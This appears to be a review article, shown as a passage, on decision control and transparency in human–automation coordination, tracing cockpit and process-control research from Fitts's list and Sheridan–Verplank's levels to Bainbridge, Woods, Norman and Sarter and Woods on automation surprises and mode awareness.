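# Decision control and transparency in human–automation coordination

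## What decision control and transparency mean

Human–automation coordination is how people and machines fit their actions together when each depends on what the other does. Automation here means a machine carrying out a function that a person did or could do, such as an autopilot flying an aircraft. Researchers in aviation, process control, robotics and defence have studied such pairings for more than seventy years, and some of their work focuses on two features of a machine's design, decision control and transparency. Decision control concerns who may propose, choose, approve, veto, carry out and undo an action. Transparency is how much the machine communicates about what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

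### One descent, four autopilots

An airline crew descending towards Chicago Midway received three text messages from air traffic control in less than two minutes. The controller first cleared them to descend to flight level 210, about 21,000 feet, then instructed them to cross a point named MEGGZ at 11,000 feet. Their account appears in *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023), a set of reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a US database to which pilots report incidents anonymously.

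Clearances like these specify where the aircraft must be, but not when to start the descent, how steep to make it or how fast to fly. On a modern airliner, the vertical navigation function (VNAV) can determine all three. It computes a vertical profile for the flight and, as MITRE's *Intro VNAV* (2010) describes, sends the autopilot and autothrottle the commands to follow it. Four designs of this function could make identical calculations and differ only in whether the function waits for the pilot's approval and whether it displays its plan.

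If the automation acts alone and displays nothing, it lowers the nose and reduces thrust to idle at the point it has calculated, and the pilot learns of the descent from the altimeter. She can disconnect the autopilot or switch to a simpler mode, but only after the descent has begun. If the descent seems early, she can't easily tell whether the plan is sound or based on a wrong wind entry.

With a display added and nothing else changed, the pilot can see where the descent will begin, at what speed, and which crossing restriction shaped the plan. She can check this against the clearance and intervene before the descent starts, but she doesn't have to. If she is talking to the controller when the descent is due, the aircraft descends anyway.

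If the display is removed and the function has to wait for the pilot, a prompt lights up with ACCEPT and REJECT, and the aircraft holds its altitude until she presses one. She can prevent any descent but can't judge the proposed one, because the prompt doesn't show its speed, its steepness or the restriction it has to meet. She may press ACCEPT out of habit, or REJECT out of caution and arrive over the crossing point too high.

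If a function displays its plan and waits for a response, the pilot can check the plan and then approve it, refuse it or ask for a later start while the aircraft is still level. This takes time, and if three messages arrive in two minutes, the aircraft may pass the best point to start its descent while she is still reading.

Real VNAV functions fit none of these designs exactly. In *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function*, Sherry, Feary and colleagues (2001) examined a NASA research version that they considered representative of those on Boeing and Airbus aircraft. The pilot engages the function with a button, and in doing so approves in advance a series of choices that she has not seen. The function selects an altitude target from a list of as many as sixteen, a speed target from as many as twenty-six, and the control mode for flying to them. It also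 changes mode by itself, for example from a path mode to a speed mode when the aircraft exceeds the planned speed by more than a threshold, typically 20 knots. Cockpit displays of the time generally did not show this threshold. In descent and approach, the same button can engage any one of six trajectories.

### The parts of decision control

Decision control includes more than whether the pilot must approve. A designer can assign each of the following to the person, the machine, or both.

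| Part | Meaning | In the descent |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Put forward a possible action | The function computes a starting point and a speed |
| Choose | Settle on one action among several | The pilot prefers a fixed rate of descent to an idle-thrust one |
| Approve | Give the consent without which nothing happens | The pilot presses ACCEPT before the aircraft leaves its altitude |
| Veto | Stop an action that would otherwise go ahead | The pilot cancels a descent due to begin in thirty seconds |
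| Execute | Carry the action out | The autopilot lowers the nose and the autothrottle reduces thrust |
| Take back | Halt or reverse an action after it has begun | The pilot levels off halfway down |

Approval and veto differ in what happens when the pilot does nothing. The aircraft stays level under a rule of approval and descends under a rule of veto. Taking back a decision has physical limits that the other parts of decision control lack. An aircraft can climb again, using more fuel and time, but nobody can recall a weapon that has already hit.

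Airliners already separate several of these parts. On the Boeing 737 MAX, according to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, data received by radio link can stay pending until the crew acts on it, and the crew has separate controls for accepting or rejecting it, loading it, erasing a modification and executing one. The order of the parts can also vary. NAV CANADA's *GOLD reroute procedures* (2026) notes that several airlines have their crews load, review and execute a new route before replying "WILCO" (will comply) to the controller, because switching back and forth between two displays can lead to errors. Two people may also share the human role. L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook US Domestic En Route CPDLC* (2026) recommends that both pilots read each message independently and silently, then agree on what it means before they act.

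The usual word for holding a share of decision control is authority. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defined it as the ability to make decisions without needing approval from another member of the operation. (EASA (2026), a revision of that paper issued for comment, extends the guidance to operations where the human user may be remote or absent.) It is safer to treat authority as a right that the design or the operator grants, and to keep ability separate. For example, the pilot with an ACCEPT button and no display has the right to refuse a bad descent but lacks the means to recognise one.

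### The parts of transparency

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) defines a transparent machine as one that conveys what it is doing, why it is doing it, what it will do next, its uncertainty, and its limits. A machine can omit any one of these five and still convey the others.

The present state, such as the current mode and target, is the easiest to display. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who can see that the robot has reached the step "identify life signs" has no cause for alarm. If she believed it was returning to base, she would have reason to suspect a fault.

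The reasons for an automated system's behavior are harder to make transparent, as the VNAV function shows. Controllers sometimes ask a crew to descend faster, and the pilot responds by extending the airbrakes. Sherry and colleagues explain that when VNAV is holding the aircraft to a computed path, the airbrakes slow the aircraft but don't change its rate of descent. The pilot may know which mode is active and still be baffled, because the display doesn't show what the mode is meant to achieve.

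To show the next action, a display has to change before the action happens. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends displays that make changes between modes clear, because the user's expectations depend on them. For the descent, this would mean warning that a mode change is near instead of showing a new label after the change.

Uncertainty is how much doubt there is about a particular output. A descent plan based on an old wind forecast deserves less confidence than one based on a fresh measurement, but the two look the same if the screen shows only a line. Limits are the conditions in which the machine generally works badly. For example, the sensors on Lyons's robot detect life signs less reliably in mountains. An operator who knows this can send another machine or a human search party, or let the robot continue and give less weight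 to what it finds.

Transparency and decision control are distinct concepts, but they overlap somewhat in practice. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) lists them under separate headings, treating information sharing as mostly one-way reporting and control as a two-way negotiation in which the human sets the bounds of the robot's action. But Lyons wants the robot to convey which tasks are its own and which are the human's, so part of what a transparent machine shows is how decision control is divided. A request for approval also gives the human some information, though not much. Even an autopilot that waits for approval and hides its plan reveals that a descent is about to begin. Anyone who wants to vary one factor while holding the other constant has to account for this overlap.

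### Seeing into a machine and seeing through it

The word "transparent" has a second technical use, almost opposite to the one above. Van de Merwe and colleagues call the two uses "seeing into" and "seeing through". Seeing into a machine means observing its workings, while seeing through it means no longer noticing it, as with a clean window.

Engineers who build remotely operated robots usually call a system transparent when the operator doesn't notice the equipment. In *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, Alonso and de la Puente (2018) explain that in a transparent system of this type, the distant arm tracks the operator's hand exactly and the operator perceives the remote place as if she were there. A delay on the communication link reduces transparency because it makes her aware of the equipment. An exoskeleton is transparent in the same sense when it follows the wearer's limbs without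 noticeable resistance. Because "transparency" has so many meanings, Alonso and de la Puente call it a "suitcase word", a phrase they borrow from Marvin Minsky.

Other fields also distinguish seeing through a machine from seeing into it. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024) traces the distinction in philosophy, where the two senses are called "transparency in use" and "reflective transparency". *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) observes that in research on human–computer interaction, the word is more likely to refer to information that stays out of sight. A machine can be transparent in one sense but not the other. For example, when an autopilot starts a descent so smoothly that nobody in the cockpit notices, the crew is seeing through the automation but not into it. From here on, "transparency" means seeing into the machine.

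### The person's side

The remaining terms describe what the person does and what happens in her head.

In the cockpit, coordination means that a pilot finishes her landing briefing before the point when she expects the autopilot to start descending, and the autopilot keeps to the altitude limit she has set. In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches and intervenes while a machine handles the moment-to-moment control, as when a pilot flies with VNAV engaged. Lyons expected military operators to move from steering a single drone by remote control to supervising several robots.

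Situation awareness means perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. This standard definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley in 1995, and EASA adopts it. For example, a pilot who only reads on the gauge that the thrust is at idle has perception, but also needs to understand that the aircraft is still above its path and foresee that it will cross the next point too high.

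Mental workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited mental resources. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that transparency could increase or reduce it. More information on the screen gives the pilot more to take in, but it may also save them from working out what the autopilot is doing from the altimeter and the throttle levers.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will do what one needs, while reliance is the act of depending on it. They often go together, but a pilot who is too busy to fly the descent herself may leave it to an autopilot she trusts very little.

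*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

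Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the condition the alarm is meant to detect is. Suppose a warning system detects 99 of every 100 real faults and gives a false alarm on one in 100 healthy flights. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 flights, the system will produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones over that period. A pilot who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will also ignore it when the fault is real.

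The same authors say that how well people monitor automation depends partly on how visible its state indicators are, which is a matter of transparency. They use a third term, abuse, for the practice of automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, when designers and managers leave the operator whatever jobs remain. Abuse is a fault in how they allocate decision control, and in the authors' view it promotes both misuse and disuse.

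### Older names, and the claim

Both terms cover older ones. Decision control includes authority and function allocation, which is how tasks are divided between person and machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale of 1978 was an early attempt to put these divisions in order. Transparency includes feedback, the information a machine returns about its own behaviour, and observability, the ease with which a person can see its present state and coming changes. The aviation researcher Charles Billings had both decision control and transparency in mind when he wrote that "the human operator must be involved and informed" (quoted by Sherry and colleagues).

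Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers must build in both observability and directability from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what automated agents are doing and will do next. Directability means that users can redirect those agents fluently when they recognise a need to intervene.

This suggests a testable claim that the two factors interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other. A display of the descent plan should help a pilot more if she can still stop the descent, and being able to stop it should help more if she can see the plan. But the two effects might simply add up, so that the display helps equally whether or not the autopilot waits for the pilot. Or each factor might substitute for the other. If a prompt already makes the pilot look up and think, the display may add little,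 and transparency would then matter most when the autopilot acts alone.

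## From dividing tasks to supervising machines, 1951 to 1985

In the earliest research on people and automation, psychologists and engineers wanted to know which tasks to give to a person and which to a machine. This was a simpler problem than how decision control and transparency affect each other.

### Fitts's list

In 1950, the US Air Navigation Development Board funded ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts, to plan a programme of research on air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) argued that a decision to build any piece of equipment depends on the question "What should men do and what should machines do?" They gave a general answer in a list of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

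| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
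| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The list suggests giving each task to whichever performs it better, human or machine. According to de Winter and Dodou, Fitts and his colleagues also wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would one day do, and that cost, training and the need to maintain skills might affect the choice. They urged "great caution" about assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down. They thought a controller could not decide intelligently in an emergency without having followed the traffic for a short time beforehand. In 1962, Fitts called the effort to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

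Machines have since become better than people at several tasks in the left-hand column, such as storing information for long periods and recognising many kinds of pattern. Designers can accommodate such changes by moving the task to the other column. The rule's more lasting weakness is that it treats each task separately. For the descent towards Midway, it would assign calculating the profile to the VNAV function and interpreting an odd instruction to the pilot. Both choices are sensible, but the pilot needs to know the profile to judge the instruction, and the function needs the restriction she has accepted to calculate the profile. The rule doesn't specify when either should inform the other, whose choice stands if they conflict, or what the pilot must have seen before she takes over.

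Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a broader criticism in *MABA–MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). "MABA–MABA" is a common abbreviation of "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou report that Dekker and Woods rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. They also objected to treating a machine as a simple substitute for a person, because automating one task changes the remaining work. They advised developers to stop asking who does what and consider how a machine could become a good team player.

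De Winter and Dodou reply that engineers still have to decide whether to automate a given function, and that theories of teamwork give them no explicit answer. Fitts's list gives one, and it also describes fairly well what engineers have automated, which is mostly routine work. This is a good defence of the list as an account of who gets which task, but a weaker one against Dekker and Woods, because de Winter and Dodou accept that the list leaves out lost skill and the other ways automation changes human work.

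### Ten levels between manual and automatic

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under a US Navy contract, on underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. Supervisory control was the compromise, because fixed programs couldn't do the many undersea jobs that differ each time, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could work alone.

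In the same laboratory, for example, T. L. Brooks was building a system that an operator could teach to remove a nut. The operator placed the arm's hand on the nut, recorded the position, then recorded a half turn. The program then made the arm pull outwards and measured the resistance. If the force exceeded a set level, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and repeated the turn. The operator could take back control by pressing a stop button or pulling on her control arm. By then the two arms might be in different positions, and the handover could not finish until they matched.

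Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers a single decision at a time, so one machine can be at different levels for different decisions.

| Level | Who finds the options and chooses | Who starts the action | When the human is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does both | The human | She makes the decision herself |
| 2 | The computer finds options, the human chooses | The human | Before the action |
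| 3 | The computer also suggests one, but the human may choose another | The human | Before the action |
| 4 | The computer chooses, and the human may or may not go along | The human | Before the action |
| 5 | The computer | The computer, if the human approves | Before the action |
| 6 | The computer | The computer, unless the human stops it | Before the action, in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer | The computer | Afterwards, always |
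| 8 | The computer | The computer | Afterwards, only if she asks |
| 9 | The computer | The computer | Afterwards, only if the computer decides she should know |
| 10 | The computer, which also decides whether to do the job at all | The computer | Only if the computer decides she should know |

Up to level 7, each step gives the computer more decision control. It proposes options at level 2, recommends one at level 3, chooses at level 4 and starts the action at level 5 if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action, and at level 7 the human loses that veto. From level 7 to level 9, the computer always chooses and acts, and the levels differ only in whether the human is told what it did. This is a narrow difference in transparency, because the computer doesn't report why it acted or what it will do next.

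A single number therefore stands for two variables. Of the four autopilots described earlier, the two that wait for ACCEPT are both at level 5, although one displays its plan and the other displays nothing. The two that act alone also differ only in their displays, yet one is at about level 6 and the other is between levels 8 and 10. An experimenter who compared level 5 with level 8 would change both who decides and what the human knows, and couldn't tell which change had affected the human's performance.

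The original table also laid out each level as a workflow, listing the human's and the computer's steps in separate columns with verbs such as "request", "select", "approve", "start" and "tell", so a reader could see what each party was waiting for. Later versions, including one published in 2000 with a model of automation by stages, shortened each level to a single line. These versions are easier to use for rating a machine, but they omit the exchange between human and computer, the part of the table that dealt with coordination.

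### Wiener and Curry's questions

By 1980, microprocessors had made it possible to automate much of what airline crews did by hand. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, wrote that the question was no longer whether designers could automate a function but whether they should. They also listed a problem that involved both decision control and transparency. They asked whether an automatic system that is about to change the aircraft's configuration should make the change and inform the crew or wait for the crew to acknowledge it, and whether it should explain why.

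Wiener and Curry left both questions open, but one of their accident cases shows what can happen when a machine acts first. Shortly after a Swift Aire Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles in 1979, an automatic device feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the wind as if the engine had failed. The engine was working, but a hydraulic hose in the device's sensing mechanism had broken. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific. People died. The device was meant to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine. Because they don't describe what the crew could see in the cockpit, we can't tell whether a request for approval or a better display would have saved the aircraft.

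In other cases, machines stopped working without attracting attention. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were trying to fix a landing-gear light while the autopilot held the aircraft at 2,000 feet. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. An altitude alert chimed and a radar operator asked an ambiguous question, but the crew flew into the ground without noticing they were descending. A Pan American 707 lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic after its autopilot also disengaged quietly.

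Wiener and Curry also distinguished between automating control, as with an autopilot that the pilot monitors, and automating monitoring, as with a warning system that operates while the pilot flies. A designer can add either without the other. They credited ground proximity warnings with a dramatic fall in collisions with terrain after the US government required the warnings on airliners in 1974, even though pilots complained of false alarms. But alarms had multiplied, and a Boeing 747 had 455 separate warnings and cautions. The industry hoped to build "smart" systems that would suppress false alarms and rank the real ones. Wiener and Curry asked whether crews could check such complicated logic or would come to depend on it.

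Their memorandum is a research agenda illustrated with short accident summaries, and they warned against inferring simple causes from those summaries. They also suggested that moderately reliable equipment might be worse than very unreliable or very reliable equipment. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect failures and are practised at handling them, while very reliable equipment seldom fails. Moderately reliable equipment may work well enough to seem dependable and then fail when nobody is ready.

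### What automation leaves to the operator

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators to eliminate human error, according to Strauch (2017). His paper, *Ironies of Automation*, is a tribute to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge and reuses the title of her 1983 paper. Bainbridge, writing mainly about process plants, had argued that automating a process may increase the difficulties with its operators.

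Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who can end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, whether or not they suit a person. The two most important are monitoring the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone who can.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who wants to move a process to a new level makes few adjustments, and the output rises smoothly. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge wrote that a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching an automatic controller may have become an inexperienced one. When he takes over and the output swings, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the adjustment. Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves, which they acquire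 by acting on it and seeing the results, also fades without use. The operators of early automated plants had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have that experience.

An airline training manager told Wiener and Curry that good first officers became inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline doubled these pilots' en route training time when they moved to the older 707. Many pilots were already switching off the autopilot regularly to stay in practice. However, Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill as a contributing factor.

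An operator also needs a current picture of the process, including what they expect to happen and what they plan to do about it. Building this picture takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller does not have this time and must act on very little information.

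People monitoring a display where almost nothing happens can't keep their visual attention on it for much more than half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the operator can't check each decision as it happens if the designer installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than he can. He can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

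These difficulties combine when the operator has to take over, usually because something unusual has happened. He then needs more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but automation has reduced his skill and the emergency has increased his workload. Bainbridge concluded that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. The most successful systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may therefore require the greatest investment in training.

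Her evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Experiments going back to 1950 supported her point about the limits of sustained attention, while her remarks about later generations of operators were a forecast. She also cites studies in which automation sometimes helped. Ephrath and Young found that people did better with manual control when they had a single variable to manage, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots in an aircraft emergency planned in more depth when the autopilot was flying, presumably because they had time to think.

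### Bainbridge's proposals for displays and shared decisions

Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift to keep operators in practice. She also suggested that displays show target values alongside actual ones, and that basic information stay available on separately wired instruments in case the computer failed. Operators shouldn't have to switch between screens in the middle of one decision. Automatic controllers can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, so she wanted them to monitor the process for unusual movements and to fail in an obvious way.

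She went further, arguing that when an operator has to follow the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and criteria he can understand and work at a speed he can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. Otherwise he can't trace a decision back to the point where he disagrees with it. On this view, transparency can affect how a machine should reach its decisions as well as what it displays.

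Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have to work out what it means. Bainbridge also speculated that if a display is so clear that the operator takes it in without thinking, he may respond quickly in normal conditions but learn little that would help him in abnormal ones.

For shared decisions, Bainbridge considered computers that advise operators, check the effects of their actions or take over some decisions when they are busy, and each had a drawback. An operator following advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions himself, and gets no practice at thinking. Ephrath had described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's. In a scheme by Chu and Rouse, the computer took over decisions when one task was waiting if the operator was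 controlling manually, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was on. Bainbridge agreed that in any such scheme the operator must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. Otherwise, the same problems arise as in a human team that hasn't agreed on who is responsible for what.

### Responsibility without authority

Two years later, David Woods, then at the engineering company Westinghouse, extended this concern to expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), he described a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts a session, and the machine requests data and offers a solution. The user may be able to ask for a justification before accepting or rejecting the solution. Woods wrote that the designer of such a system uses the human as an interface between the machine and its environment.

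The user remains responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the machine, but she hasn't helped frame the problem or weigh the alternatives, and can only accept or reject what the machine proposes. If the consequences for her of wrongly overruling it would be too serious, she may accept whatever it proposes. Or she may protect herself by finding reasons to reject everything. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double bind. It doesn't arise in the same way when a doctor refers a patient to a specialist, because the specialist generally takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

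Woods invented his consultant and left readers to judge how closely real products resembled it. He cited reports of the double bind among users of earlier decision aids and in industrial automation, and quoted a complaint about software for laying out integrated circuits. The program is built to do the whole job itself, but it leaves five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. The engineer has to rethink the problem from the beginning because he doesn't know why the program placed anything where it did. Better explanations would help him, but Woods had heard developers worry that a series of them might reveal enough for competitors to copy a product.

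Woods noted that signal detection theory can model how well people filter a machine's proposals. The theory separates a person's sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell bad proposals from good ones, from her criterion, meaning how much evidence she wants before rejecting one. Greater transparency could improve her sensitivity, while the penalty for a mistaken override affects her criterion. In the standard form of the model, sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence against bad proposals and against good ones, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a better display raises sensitivity from 1 to 2. If she may mistakenly reject one good proposal in ten, the share of bad proposals she catches rises from 39% to 76%. If she may mistakenly reject only one in a thousand, it rises from 2% to 14%. The same display helps her far less when she has little real authority to refuse,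 which is one way transparency and decision control could interact.

Woods preferred a computer that helps people reach their own decisions. He drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of advisers who helped university staff and students use computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser controlled the conversation, asked for particular facts and gave a solution with little explanation of how he had found it. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better sessions, adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. A computer that advised in this way would warn the user about side effects or missing preconditions in her plan, and could answer when she asked what would happen if she did something else.

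## Cockpit studies and automation surprises, 1989 to 1998

By the late 1980s, airlines were flying "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replaced many of the dials and a flight management system could fly most of the route. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, reported that US accident rates had stayed level or fallen during ten years of flying highly automated airliners with two pilots. He also listed accidents in which automation had failed to warn the crew, had reached its limits without the crew noticing, or had worked as designed in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. The Air Transport Association, which represented US airlines, now doubted the 1970s assumption that designers should automate as much as possible, and some critics blamed "overautomation".

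### Norman's three incidents

Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the real fault was a lack of feedback. He compared three incidents, one of which involved no automation.

In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power over the Pacific. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

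An autopilot on a three-engine airliner compensated in the same way for a fuel leak that had unbalanced the wings. This time the flight engineer saw the fuel level dropping in a tank that wasn't supposed to be feeding the engines and told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft, which was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, began to roll.

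The incident without automation was the crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer told the captain that their approach was too low, but the captain didn't answer because he was incapacitated, and may already have died of a heart attack. He hardly ever answered anyway, and often flew low. He was also the president of the airline, which had just hired the first officer.

Norman asked readers to imagine a captain who hands control to a first officer instead of an autopilot. A first officer who had to keep increasing a correction would probably mention it, but the autopilots made the same corrections without any announcement. Crews could see the control wheel move, because an autopilot physically moves it, but the movement was easy to miss. When Norman took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer overlooked the wheel even though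 he had read the report of the original incident.

The Cape Cod crash shows that silence can be dangerous even when it comes from a person rather than a machine, but missing feedback doesn't fully explain the crash. US accident investigators thought the steep path, high airspeed and rapid descent should have worried the first officer anyway. They cited a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and first officers were very reluctant to take control. The first officer on Cape Cod, who survived, got no answer from his captain, but he may also have felt that he had no right to take over.

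### Less intelligent or more intelligent?

Norman thought automation had reached an awkward intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over routine work but couldn't handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a human colleague would. He proposed making it either less or more intelligent.

A pilot flying the 747 by hand would have felt the growing correction, but she would also have had to hold the aircraft steady for the whole flight. Norman himself credited automation with saving fuel and helping to reduce accidents.

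Making automation more intelligent was harder. Norman wrote that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusual compensation, but the next incident would involve a different system and a slightly different fault. A general solution needed a machine that nobody in 1989 knew how to build. It would have to infer from the control settings, for example, that fuel shouldn't be leaving one tank while another was feeding the engines. It would also have to determine when to report a problem, since alarms that sounded at a single fixed threshold already irritated crews.

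The proposal treats control and reporting as one ability, but a machine can be good at controlling an aircraft and bad at reporting what it is doing, as the Cape Cod captain was. An autopilot with more power to compensate and no better display might have held the 747 level for longer and then handed it over in a worse state. A simple gauge showing how much correction the autopilot had left would have needed very little intelligence. Norman's incidents therefore support better feedback more strongly than they support a move to either extreme. He also explained that feedback was so often missing because the automation works without it, so a designer can finish the job without noticing the omission.

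### What pilots did not understand

Earl Wiener, who had earlier worked with Curry on cockpit automation, surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757 in the late 1980s. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft said the automation still surprised them. He summed up the problem in three questions pilots commonly asked: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Later definitions of transparency cover the same three questions.

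Nadine Sarter and David Woods, at Ohio State University, wanted to know what the automation surprises were. Their *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) brought together a survey, an experiment and a paper on modes, which were published in 1992, 1994 and 1995 respectively.

The survey went to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that there were modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots with experiences to report may have been more likely to reply, so the percentage is less useful than the reports themselves. The largest group, 63 reports, concerned vertical navigation. In 25 of them, pilots said they couldn't picture the path that the computer had calculated. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilot hadn't commanded.

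One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they didn't change the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the displayed start of the descent, the aircraft stayed level with every automatic system engaged. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the crew worked out why. Once they started the descent, the aircraft dived at 6,000 feet per minute as the computer tried to get it back to the descent path, and this set off an alert at air traffic control.

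In the experiment, twenty pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the twenty had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but the group did much worse in unusual situations.

Before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again after a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left this step out, and one of the four who included it didn't know why it mattered. Only five pilots knew when the mode for abandoning a landing would become available. Seven knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the landing beams.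 They would need to do this quickly if a controller told them to turn away from other traffic.

During the approach, the experimenters also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The main display indicated this failure only by removing symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

In this experiment, pilots described some actions instead of performing them, and a pilot who forgot the autothrottle in conversation might still feel the levers move under her hand in flight. All twenty used the same displays and modes, so the experiment shows what they didn't know but not whether a better display or a simpler function would have helped more. The difficulty seems to depend heavily on the function. When Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*,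 later asked 202 airline pilots to explain five surprising events, the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86%.

The experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment had learned to choose their automation according to how much time they had. At low altitude, 93% of them intercepted a course using the mode control panel, whose simpler modes generally hold one target until the pilot gives another. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, where they had more time, 79% used vertical navigation. Pilots in the earlier studies had described the panel as somewhere to "escape" to when the computer became too complicated. These choices support the "less intelligent" half of Norman's proposal, at least for busy periods. Wiener used the term "clumsy" for automation that helps most when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot.

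### From mode error to mode awareness

Psychologists already knew about mode errors, in which a person does the right thing for one mode while the machine is in another. According to *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000), the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in January 1992 tried to program a descent angle of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit the ground miles short of the runway. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) reproduced this confusion in a simulator by secretly triggering vertical speed mode while airline pilots believed they were commanding an angle. Ten of the twelve pilots didn't detect the rapid descent until the aircraft was well off its path.

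Sarter and Woods thought that the idea of mode error, which came from devices such as word processors, was too narrow for a modern cockpit. A word processor changes mode only when the user changes it. A flight management system can also change mode by itself, so a pilot who doesn't notice a change that calls for action can err by failing to act. They used the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track and anticipate these changes.

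### An altitude capture, step by step

Everett Palmer recorded an example during a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) describe the events in detail in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*.

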